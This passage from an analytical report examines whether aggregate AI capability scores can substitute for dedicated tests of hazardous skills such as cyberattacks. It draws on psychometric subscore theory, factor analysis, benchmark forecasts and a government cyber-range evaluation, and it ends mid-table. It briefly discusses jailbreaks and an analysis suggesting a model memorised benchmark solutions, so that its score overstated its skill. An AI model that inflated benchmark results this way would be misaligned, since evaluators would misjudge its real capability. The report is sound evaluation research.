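All of these explanations could be partly true, but they have different implications for when an aggregate score would stop working as a warning. If a shared ability causes the correlations, a model with a high score is likely to be good at dangerous tasks that nobody trained it for. If common training targets cause them, the warning works only while developers keep training for a similar mixture of tasks, and a company that concentrated on cyber could produce a model like Model C. If release date explains most of the correlations, the score will be good at distinguishing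 this year's models from last year's, but much worse at distinguishing two models released in the same month.

### Thermometers and price indexes

A score is called reflective when it reflects a common cause of the measurements it combines. For example, several thermometers in a room agree because the temperature causes all their readings. Removing one makes the temperature estimate slightly less precise but doesn't change what is being estimated, and a fault in one thermometer doesn't change the room's temperature.

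A consumer price index summarises the prices of bread, rent and fuel, but it doesn't cause any of them to rise. Removing rent would change what the index measures.

Hardy and colleagues apply this distinction to leaderboards, where some scores summarize benchmark results and others estimate an ability assumed to have produced them. The Intelligence Index is a summary. The ECI has the form of a reflective score, because its equation derives the expected result on every benchmark from one capability number. However, a good fit doesn't establish that such a capability exists, since the same kind of equation also fits the five tests with no skill in common.

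An experiment would be more informative than another correlation. A developer could train a model on tasks like those in one benchmark and see whether its scores on the other benchmarks improved. If they did, the training would probably have strengthened something the benchmarks share. If only the score on the first benchmark improved, a summary score would still rise, even though the model had become no better at anything else.

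A score that summarizes several capabilities can still be a good basis for decisions. Central banks use price indexes to help set interest rates, even though no single underlying price exists. But the choice of tests is then part of the score's definition, so a developer can't justify leaving out biology by arguing that the other tests measure the same ability.

The choice between a summary and an estimated ability can matter most among the strongest models. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on their leaderboard by the general factor, after adjusting for things like who had submitted them. The resulting order was similar to the published one, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the published top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent. About 90 per cent remained in the top tenth. These were open models, many of them variants of one another, on a leaderboard that stopped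 taking submissions in March 2025, so the figures may not apply to today's leading systems. But they suggest that a high cut-off could select quite different models depending on which kind of score it used.

### How many factors to keep

A factor analysis of twelve tests can produce many factors, most of them trivial, so the analyst needs a rule for which to keep. The common rules use a factor's eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for, measured in units of one test's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The analyst generates random datasets with the same number of models and tests, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95 per cent of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random data.

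Maimon and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu reports that they used Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained. With so few models and so many tests, Kaiser's rule keeps factors too readily, since even purely random scores would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Some of the eight factors could therefore be noise. But 44 benchmarks probably cover more kinds of skill than twelve do, so we would also expect a higher count if models really had several distinct abilities.

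Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers on the same data. In Zhu's 96 configurations, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91. Parallel analysis kept one factor because only the first eigenvalue exceeded its threshold from random data (1.79 for the first, 1.57 for the second). Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, also kept one. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra complexity, favoured four.

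Finding one factor here means only that there was no sign of a second large one. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, and the first leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. A second factor would have needed almost two-thirds of that to pass the threshold of 1.57. Even a real, distinct cyber ability would have had little chance of passing if it affected only one or two tests.

Hardy and colleagues used more than one criterion to compare six possible structures. One was how well each structure predicted answers it had not been fitted to, measured by the probability of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A single general factor scored 0.90. Their preferred structure, in which each question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, scored 0.95. The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations best but scored only 0.77, a sign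 that it had fitted noise. Treating the six benchmarks as unrelated also scored 0.95, so prediction alone did not favour a general factor, but doing so left the correlations between benchmarks unexplained.

### Predicting the benchmark left out

Zhu's main question was whether "economic" benchmarks measure something that a general score misses. Four of his twelve benchmarks were economic. GDPval tests paid professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 is an older version of the command-line test in the Intelligence Index, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that serve customers. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. According to his own computer's records, he saved the plan 59 minutes before he captured the data, though he deposited the plan publicly only later.

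Parallel analysis, the preset rule for choosing the number of factors, kept only one even after the adjustment for release date, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of general knowledge also loaded on that factor, at 0.69, which was higher than the loadings of two economic benchmarks. No rule had selected the three-factor solution, and Zhu treats the pattern as exploratory.

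His second test, of predictive validity, hid the results of one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. He fitted the method on four-fifths of the configurations and checked it on the rest, recalculating the factors for each split so that the configurations he was predicting did not influence them. The table gives the share of variance that each predictor explained across the four benchmarks, using the statistical method that worked best for that predictor.

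| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| First of the three factors alone | 0.110 |
| All three factors | 0.808 |
| All three factors, with details of the model | 0.800 |

The three factors did slightly better than the plain mean, reducing the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement in squared error was 0.019 to 0.055, but for τ²-Bench alone the interval included zero. The first factor did very poorly, which is a reason not to use it as a general score simply because it carries most of the common variance. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction.

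The advantage of three factors also depends on the prediction method. The comparison used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights on its predictors small. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits. With these methods, using three factors instead of the mean raised the squared error on all four benchmarks, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. The linear result is more credible, because the tree methods were less accurate even with the mean and 96 configurations are few for such methods. But the plan had not specified a method, so the advantage needs confirmation on new data.

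If the improvement is genuine, it isn't special to economic tasks, because the three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks slightly more on average. The results also don't show how well the economic benchmarks could be predicted without one another, since Zhu hid only one at a time. When he predicted Terminal-Bench v2.1, for instance, the predictors still included a harder set of terminal tasks. He did not run the tougher test of hiding all the economic benchmarks together.

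The two findings can both be right. Models could differ mostly along one dimension while the smaller differences still help with prediction. Similarly, tall people tend to have long arms and legs, so body measurements mostly reflect overall size, but a tailor who measures the arms and legs will cut a better suit than one who knows only the customer's height. For a developer, this means that the mean retains most of the information, and that keeping the separate results as well takes no extra testing and may help. These findings may not extend to hazardous capabilities, since none of the twelve benchmarks was designed to measure one.

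### Whether a theory has to come first

These analyses start from the results and look for abilities that might explain them. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should start with a theory instead. A nomological network, a term from Cronbach and Meehl, is a theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to what people can observe. In this view, a word such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from those relations, so researchers should set them out before they build and name a benchmark.

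For reasoning, the network might include tasks such as continuing a sequence, completing a logical argument and planning several steps ahead. It might also predict that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task, check that independently made benchmarks for the same task agree, and compare the actual correlations with the predicted ones. If the correlations didn't match, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is less mature.

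A similar check would be useful for cyber skill. If it is a distinct ability, two independent cyber tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a biology test. If the cyber tests correlated at 0.80 with each other and at 0.79 with the biology test, their results would give almost no reason to report a separate cyber ability, even if the tests were difficult and realistic. Kearns makes the same argument about mathematics benchmarks that are no more closely related to one another than to history trivia.

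Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The first, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the ability exist and cause the test results. That is hard to establish for AI models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as addition. In the second, Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports each inference from a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives too little guidance on what the score is supposed to measure.

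Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, provide evidence that a model's score for a named skill depends on assumptions about which skills each task requires. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and estimated skills from the answers in several ways. In one, they attributed poor results at recommending films to weak social reasoning alone. When they also allowed for a lack of general knowledge, their estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher, although the models' answers were the same.

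Nobody has a well-supported theory of this kind for AI models. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, partly so that words such as "reasoning" keep their everyday meaning. But Ilić and Gignac tried to fit that theory to their 591 models and failed. Confirming that any two abilities are unrelated would also be hard when every pair of benchmarks on a leaderboard is positively correlated. Freiesleben accepts that the network for AI models may differ from the human one. Researchers would then have to revise the theory using benchmark results and test the new version on other models, which takes time.

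Jo and Wilson argue that an explicit theory makes clearer what a score is predicting. They describe an opposing view that a benchmark's main job is to predict real outcomes, such as safety incidents, whether or not anyone can interpret the score. They agree that interpretation should not replace prediction. Even without a theory of what it measured, the plain mean in Zhu's study explained most of the variance in hidden results.

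This reply is convincing when the score triggers further testing, because the developer can check the predictions against the later results and adjust the cut-off if they are poor. It is less convincing when a model differs from those used to check the predictions, perhaps because its developer used a new training method or trained it for one narrow purpose. Past accuracy is then a weak guide, and the developer needs some understanding of why the scores were correlated to judge whether they still will be. A developer who wants to skip the cyber tests because a model's general score is low needs the same understanding, since there will be no cyber results to correct a wrong prediction.

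## When a broad battery predicts a specific ability better than a narrow test

If a test of a model's cyberattack skills is short or noisy, the model's results in mathematics, reasoning and other subjects may predict those skills better than the test does. Psychologists encountered the same problem in school exams and hiring, and worked out when it arises.

### Bandwidth and fidelity

Cronbach and Gleser's *Psychological tests and personnel decisions*, which first appeared in 1957 and had a second edition in 1965, described a trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity. Bandwidth is how much a measure covers, and fidelity is how accurately it measures each thing. Testing time is limited, so more of one usually means less of the other. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the cost:

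new reliability = g × r ÷ (1 + (g − 1) × r)

Here r is the test's present reliability and g is its new length divided by its old length. If 100 questions on one subject have a reliability of 0.90, ten questions of the same quality have a reliability of only 0.47. A tester who spreads 100 questions over ten subjects therefore learns only a little about each subject.

The breadth of the outcome also matters. According to Salgado's entry *Bandwidth-Fidelity Dilemma* (2017) in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, Cronbach and Gleser thought that broad measures, such as tests of general mental ability, could predict broad outcomes, such as overall job performance, moderately well. The most accurate predictions would come from using a narrow measure that captures the details of a specific outcome.

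Hazardous capabilities can be broad or narrow. Carrying out a whole cyberattack draws on many skills, whereas finding one type of flaw in one type of software is much narrower.

### The dispute over hiring

In 1996 researchers argued over the trade-off in personality tests for job applicants. In *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (1996) recommended broad traits such as the Big Five, five standard personality dimensions including conscientiousness. They argued that broad traits could predict overall job performance better than narrow ones, and that the supposed advantages of narrow traits came mainly from statistical artefacts.

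Critics who replied in the same issue of the journal agreed that a measure should be about as broad as the outcome it predicts. But they considered overall job performance too complex to treat as one outcome. They wanted researchers to divide it into parts and find the specific traits that predicted each. In *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson (1999) also rejected the case for broad measures and defended homogeneous ones.

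Some specialists break a cyberattack into steps and test a model on the hardest ones. This is the critics' approach, and it needs a reasonably reliable test for every step.

The evidence on mental ability seemed to favour breadth more clearly. Psychologists call the general factor in human ability tests *g*, and Ree, Earles and Teachout (1994) summed up their findings on job performance as "not much more than g". *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* lists their study among those in which specific abilities often added little or nothing to predictions, but also notes recent calls to re-examine the question.

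That finding is about how much specific abilities add to *g*, not how well a specific test predicts by itself. An arithmetic test reflects both *g* and skill at arithmetic, so it could predict an accountant's performance well and still add little for an employer who already knew the applicant's *g*. A developer who already has an aggregate score is in the same position.

### Why the hiring estimates were too high

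An employer can compare test scores with job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired the highest scorers, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, and the correlation with performance is usually lower too. This is called range restriction. Researchers often correct for it with a formula:

corrected correlation = r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

In this formula, r is the correlation among employees, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If r is 0.25 and U is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.36. If U is 1, the correlation stays at 0.25.

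Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier reviews had often corrected too much. Many of the underlying studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had hired without using the test in question. The range of their scores had probably not shrunk much, so U should have been close to 1. Sackett and colleagues concluded that selection methods were still useful but predicted performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, reports that structured interviews may be the best predictor instead.

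Other psychologists dispute these corrections. They argue that range restriction is often substantial even in studies of existing employees, and that the new estimates should have accounted for job complexity. The revision lowered the estimates for general ability, but it doesn't show that narrow ability tests are better, and a structured interview may cover many qualities. AI developers can learn from the revision that a correlation depends on the group in which it was measured, and that a correction for a different group is only as reliable as its assumptions.

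### Haberman's test

Candidates want separate marks for each subject in an exam, but each mark may depend on only a few questions. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to decide whether such a mark, or subscore, is worth reporting. It compares how accurately the subscore and the total score predict the candidate's true subscore, which is roughly the average the candidate would get over many equivalent tests. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, similarly wrote that a subscore adds value if it predicts the result of a similar future test of the subject better than the total score does.

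The same comparison works for a cyber test and a separate broad battery. Each observed score is a true score plus an error:

- cyber score N = T + E
- battery score B = G + F

T is the true cyber score, G is the battery's true score, and E and F are the errors. The derivation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, and that the predictions are linear. Accuracy is the share of the variance in T that a prediction explains, which is the squared correlation between T and the score used to predict it.

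For the cyber test, the covariance of T and N is simply the variance of T, because the error contributes nothing. The squared correlation is therefore:

var(T)² ÷ (var(T) × var(N)) = var(T) ÷ var(N)

This is the reliability of the cyber test. For the battery, the covariance of T and B equals the covariance of T and G, and the squared correlation is:

cov(T, G)² ÷ (var(T) × var(B)) = [cov(T, G)² ÷ (var(T) × var(G))] × [var(G) ÷ var(B)]

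The first bracket is the squared correlation between the two true scores, and the second is the battery's reliability. The battery is therefore the better predictor when:

(correlation of true scores)² × battery reliability > cyber test reliability

The formula also holds when the total includes the subscore, as it does in an exam. But the subscore and the total then share some errors, so their observed correlation overstates how closely they are related. *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores* (Brennan, 2011) shows how to subtract the shared error. The ECI has the same overlap with Cybench, which is one of its benchmarks. Leaving out the benchmark being predicted, as Zhu did, avoids the problem.

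### What happened in real exams

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applied the test to an exam for prospective primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The table shows how much of the variance in each true subscore the different scores explained.

| Subject | Subject score | Total score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
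| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics score was more accurate than the total. An imaginary candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, and has a total close to the average. The candidate's estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the best combination of the two. The combined estimate stays close to the one from mathematics alone because the mathematics score is reliable.

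Sinharay and colleagues then divided the mathematics and science questions into three similar, shorter forms, each with ten questions per subject. Science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on the second, but at 0.50 with total scores on the second. Adding the ten mathematics questions to the second form's science score made it a better predictor of science scores on the first.

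Apparent strengths and weaknesses often disappeared when candidates took a second form of the test. Of the 384 candidates who did well in mathematics and badly in science on the first form, only 68 per cent scored higher in mathematics than in science on the second. Of the 373 with the opposite pattern, only 49 per cent scored higher in science on the second form. A developer who saw the profile of Model C or Model B in a pair of ten-question tests should therefore repeat the tests before relying on it.

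An exam's total score often predicts a specific ability at least as well as the subscore for that ability. Sinharay and colleagues cite a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore that passed Haberman's test. In simulations, subscores usually needed about 20 questions and a correlation between true subscores below about 0.85 to pass. But Feinberg and Wainer describe a medical training exam in which one subscore clearly deserved reporting. Its reliability was 0.86, and its correlation with the rest of the exam, corrected for error, was only 0.41. The total explained 0.44 of the variance in its true score. Another subscore in the same exam had a reliability of 0.73 and a corrected correlation of 0.97 with the rest, and the total explained 0.89 of the variance in its true score.

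Even two distinct attributes may not need separate scores. In *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning*, a study of 827 questionnaire respondents, a model with separate factors for satisfaction and self-confidence fitted best. Yet the total score predicted each factor better than that factor's own subscale did (0.80 against 0.71 for satisfaction, and 0.90 against 0.71 for self-confidence). So even if cyber ability were found to be a separate factor, an aggregate score might still measure it at least as accurately as a particular cyber test.

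The broadest available score isn't always the best alternative to a narrow test. In Haberman's data from the old SAT, a US university admissions test, the verbal section predicted true scores on its 19 analogy questions better than those questions did (0.87 against 0.74). But the verbal section predicted its own true score better than the combined verbal and mathematics total did (0.91 against 0.85). Similarly, a battery of programming and cyber tests might predict a particular hacking skill better than either a short test of that skill or a general index.

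Sharma and Nadela (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, found a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an AI benchmark of very difficult questions in many subjects. Across 29 models, subject labels explained only 3.5 per cent of the variance in the main patterns of answers. Simulations suggested that the analysis would have detected clearly distinct subject abilities, though it could have missed small differences. Sharma and Nadela conclude that the subject scores do not justify separate claims about capability. On their evidence, a high biology score on this part of HLE would mostly indicate a model that is strong overall, so a developer should not treat it as a measure of biological skill.

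### A worked example

Suppose a cyber test has a reliability of 0.60, a broad battery has a reliability of 0.95, and their true scores correlate at 0.85. These figures are invented, and the real correlations for hazardous capabilities could be higher or lower.

The cyber test explains 60% of the variance in true cyber scores. The battery explains 69% (0.85² × 0.95), so it predicts them better even if it contains no cyber questions.

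Using both scores predicts the ability better than using either alone. Each score's ratio of signal to noise is its explained share divided by its unexplained share, which is 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.50, for the cyber test and 0.686 ÷ 0.314, or 2.19, for the battery. If the errors are independent, the ratios add up to 3.69, and the two scores together explain 3.69 ÷ 4.69, or 0.79.

Brennan suggests converting such comparisons into test length, because testers know what extra questions cost. The battery's ratio is 1.46 times the cyber test's, so a 100-question cyber test would need about 46 more questions of the same quality to match the battery. Adding them might be cheap if they are multiple-choice, but if they are simulated attacks that each take experts weeks to build, the expense could be a good reason to use the aggregate score as well.

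### The same tests among frontier models

The correlation of 0.85 covers models of all ages and sizes. A developer deciding which of its newest models needs cyber safeguards is comparing models with similar general ability, so their battery scores vary much less and give less basis for predicting cyber ability.

To see the effect, set the variance of both true scores to 1 across all models. The relationship between them is then:

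T = 0.85 × G + remainder

The part of cyber skill that general ability doesn't predict has a variance of 1 − 0.85², or 0.2775. The error variance is 1 ÷ 0.60 − 1, or 0.667, for the cyber test and 1 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or 0.053, for the battery.

Now suppose that the standard deviation of general ability among frontier models is only 30 per cent of its value among all models, so its variance is 0.09. If the slope, the remainder and the errors stay as they were, the calculation is:

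1. The variance of true cyber scores is 0.7225 × 0.09 + 0.2775 = 0.3425.
2. The reliability of the cyber test is 0.3425 ÷ (0.3425 + 0.667) = 0.34.
3. The reliability of the battery is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.053) = 0.63.
4. The squared correlation between the true scores is 0.7225 × 0.09 ÷ 0.3425 = 0.19.
5. The battery explains 0.19 × 0.63 = 0.12 of the variance in true cyber scores.

The cyber test is now clearly the better predictor. It explains 34 per cent of the variance, compared with 12 per cent for the broad battery, and the two together explain 39 per cent. They would be equally accurate if the standard deviation of general ability were about 65 per cent of its original value.

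In this example, the battery's estimates of cyber skill are no worse for frontier models than for other models. The next table gives the typical error of each prediction, in standard deviations of true cyber scores among all models.

| Prediction based on | All models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The group average only | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Battery | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Cyber test | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.46 |

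The battery's typical error hardly changes, but a developer who knows that a model is at the frontier already has most of the information the battery could provide, so the battery's prediction is only slightly better than the group average. The cyber test still distinguishes among models with similar general ability.

The battery can therefore still help a developer decide which models to examine closely, but it is a poor way to tell which of two frontier models has more cyber skill.

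### How much depends on the assumptions

The reversal depends heavily on the assumption that frontier models differ as much in the remainder as other models do. They might differ less if frontier developers all trained for cyber in similar ways. Halving the standard deviation of the remainder reduces its variance to 0.069. The battery then explains 0.31 of the variance in true cyber scores and the cyber test explains 0.17, so the battery is again the better predictor. Range restriction alone doesn't guarantee that a specific test will predict better.

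The size of the errors may also vary with a model's ability. Sharma and Nadela found that the HLE questions they studied were most precise for models of moderate ability and much less precise for above-average models, including the strongest. Larger errors in the cyber test would reduce its advantage over the battery at the frontier, while larger errors in the battery would increase it.

The errors may also be related. If a faulty harness prevents a model from using its tools properly, its scores on the cyber test and the battery may both fall. The results will then seem to confirm each other, and the 0.79 figure for their combined accuracy will be too high. Repeating both tests with the same harness would not reveal the problem.

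How a developer chooses the frontier group matters too. The example selects models by their true general ability, which nobody can observe. Brennan notes that when testers select people by their scores on a test, the errors in the selected people's scores no longer average zero. A model at the top of a leaderboard probably got there partly by luck, so its score probably overstates its general ability slightly.

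Finally, a straight line may describe the relationship badly. If models had almost no ability to complete an attack until their general ability reached a certain level, and then improved quickly, a line fitted to older models would underestimate the newest models.

### What the algebra cannot settle

Haberman's test evaluates predictions of the specific test's true score. For a cyber test made of capture-the-flag puzzles, that score reflects skill at the puzzles, and the calculation doesn't measure how closely this skill is related to skill at real attacks.

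Suppose that real attack skill has a correlation of 0.70 with the true score on the cyber test. The test then explains 0.49 × 0.60, or 29 per cent, of the variance in attack skill among all models. The battery's true score has a correlation of 0.85 with the cyber test's true score, so its correlation with attack skill could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.97. The battery could therefore explain anything from 5 to 90 per cent of the variance. Only evidence about real attacks, or realistic simulations of them, could narrow this range.

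Haberman's *Subscores and Validity* (2008) gives an upper limit on what the cyber test could add when a developer already has the battery score. The test cannot increase the explained share of variance in any outside outcome by more than the reliability of the part of the cyber score that the battery doesn't predict. In the worked example, that reliability is 0.28 among all models, so the cyber test could add at most 28 percentage points. It would add less if what it measured beyond the battery had little to do with real attacks.

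This low reliability also makes it hard to spot the specialised models that the Frontier Model Forum wants experts to watch for. If a developer looks for them by comparing actual cyber scores with the scores the battery predicts, 72 per cent of the variance in the differences will be error.

The correlation of 0.85 also comes from past models, and it may not hold for a new one. If a developer trains a new model intensively on cyber tasks, its cyber skill may rise by 2 standard deviations while its general ability stays the same. A prediction based only on the battery will show no increase. One based only on the cyber test will on average show an increase of 1.2 standard deviations, because it multiplies the change by the test's reliability of 0.60 to allow for luck. The combination that was most accurate for past models will show an increase of only 0.64 standard deviations, because it relies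 heavily on the battery.

A more reliable cyber test would reduce the problem. Making the test four times as long, with questions of the same quality, would raise its reliability to 0.86. Used alone, the longer test would show an increase of 1.7 standard deviations, while the combination that worked best for past models would show 1.3.

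## How well general scores track hazardous capabilities

The worked example in the last section assumed a correlation of 0.85 between general ability and cyber skill. In real models, researchers have measured correlations about that high between general ability and scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. But forecasting harm from a general score requires three inferences: from the general score to results on a specific test, from those results to what the model can do in realistic conditions, and from that ability to actual harm. The evidence is strongest for the first.

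### Knowledge of dangerous subjects

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether benchmarks promoted as safety tests measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

They calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, and it accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance. They then compared the models' ranking on this component with their ranking on each safety benchmark. For hazardous capabilities they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful to an attacker.

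Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores, so that ignorance counted as safe, and compared them with a general capability score built from twelve benchmarks. The rank correlations were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cyber, meaning that more capable models tended to know more of the hazardous material. These correlations are stronger than the average of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks, although the comparison is a little unfair because the combined score contains less noise than any single benchmark.

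The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Correlations across such a wide range are weak evidence about differences among the leading models. Ranking the models by training compute worked about as well as ranking them by the general component, with correlations of −0.911 for biology and −0.857 for cyber.

The general component was much less informative about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Its correlations with resistance to three kinds of jailbreak ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. A general score is therefore a better indicator of a model's knowledge than of whether an attacker can extract it.

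### Forecasts of agent performance

Answering questions about hacking is easier than hacking, which requires a model to take many actions in sequence. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tested whether ordinary benchmarks could predict how well models work as agents. They set aside the top tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks, fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest, and used it to predict the scores of the models they had set aside. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, even though the models used for the fit had scored much lower.

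This test was small, with only one or two strong models held out per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues summarised the ordinary benchmarks with three components rather than a single number, and the fitted curves weighted a programming test heavily. An aggregate score with little programming in it might have predicted less well.

Ruan and colleagues also addressed the worry that an ability might appear suddenly once models reach a certain level. Earlier researchers had called some tasks, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, "emergent" because performance seemed to jump from near zero. With results from 77 models instead of a handful, they found smooth curves, and they could often predict the steep part from models that were barely better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held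 up well for these tasks, none of which was an attack.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Some predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. Others first forecast a general score and then converted it into a benchmark score. The general score was either the first principal component of other benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two anonymous models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error on the frontier models, in percentage points.

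| Starting point | No general score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

A developer with a finished model can measure its general score instead of forecasting it. When Pimpale and colleagues used the actual first component, the typical error across all models was 6.8 points, compared with 14.6 points for release date alone, so the general score reflected more than how new a model was. But the six benchmarks covered subjects like mathematics, science questions and following instructions, and the error may not be similar on a cyber test.

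Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings to predict that the best agents would solve 66 per cent of Cybench by January 2026 and 90 per cent by about December 2026. The 95 per cent interval for the later date ran from April 2026 to April 2029. They expected agents with a simple harness and little tuning to reach 55 per cent in January 2026 and 90 per cent in June 2027.

Progress was faster than forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" Cybench. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find flaws in their own software. If saturation means a score of at least 90 per cent, the milestone came about eight months before the central forecast, at the very start of the forecast interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress could be faster than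 they forecast, because they fitted their curves mostly to models that predate reasoning models and did not account for models that use much more computing power per task.

Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, looks better. They expected 90 per cent around March 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent in April. However, *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, reports that OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16 per cent of the 500 problems. To score 93.9 per cent, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, even though many of them reject correct solutions. The analysis suggests that the model had memorised solutions, while Anthropic says that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement. If the analysis is right, the score overstates how well the model repairs software, even though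 the forecast of the score was accurate.

### A capability index for cyber

An aggregate score can also cover a single field. Epoch AI used a modified version of the ECI method to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks, only one of which focuses on defence, include capture-the-flag puzzles, simulated networks that a model has to take over, and known software flaws for which it has to write working attacks.

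Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. An attacker needs to do both. The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploit development, because the best models had saturated every public test of finding flaws in source code.

Some of the benchmarks needed adjusting. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent allow the kind of attack it tests. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 per cent, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score, so 292 successes counted as 50 per cent instead of 33. As with the faulty marking key, keeping the ceiling at 100 per cent would have understated the strongest models' scores most.

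On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These leads don't show whether cyber skill had improved faster than general capability, because we would also need to know how far ahead each model was of the trend in general scores.

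*How good is Mythos?* used Epoch AI's published code and the benchmark results that Anthropic had released to estimate Mythos Preview's public ECI at 160.4, about one month ahead of the general trend. With a somewhat different set of benchmarks, the estimate was 161.5, or two months ahead. Anthropic's own index gave a larger lead, but over a trend made up of Anthropic models only. If the general and cyber estimates are both right, the model's cyber skill was five or six months further ahead than its general capability, and a developer who relied on the general score would have expected a noticeably weaker attacker. The intervals overlap, though, because the general lead could have been as much as four months and the cyber lead as little as three.

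The same analysis found almost no cyber lead in the pooled results available in early May, with Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. The disagreement arises mainly because some of the earlier results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and because several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known crashes, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 81.8. The analysis treated that benchmark as unsaturated and the near tie as strong evidence against a jump. Epoch AI considered it essentially saturated and gave more weight to ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two newer tests that showed large differences.

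Epoch AI's interpretation is more convincing because it is based on the finished model and on tests hard enough to show a gap. But a developer who had to decide in April would have had only the older tests.

### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a more realistic test called "The Last Ones". It is a cyber range, or simulated computer network, in which the model has to complete 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours. The table lists the results beside public ECI scores. The ECI score for Mythos Preview is the independent estimate.

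| Model | Public ECI | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
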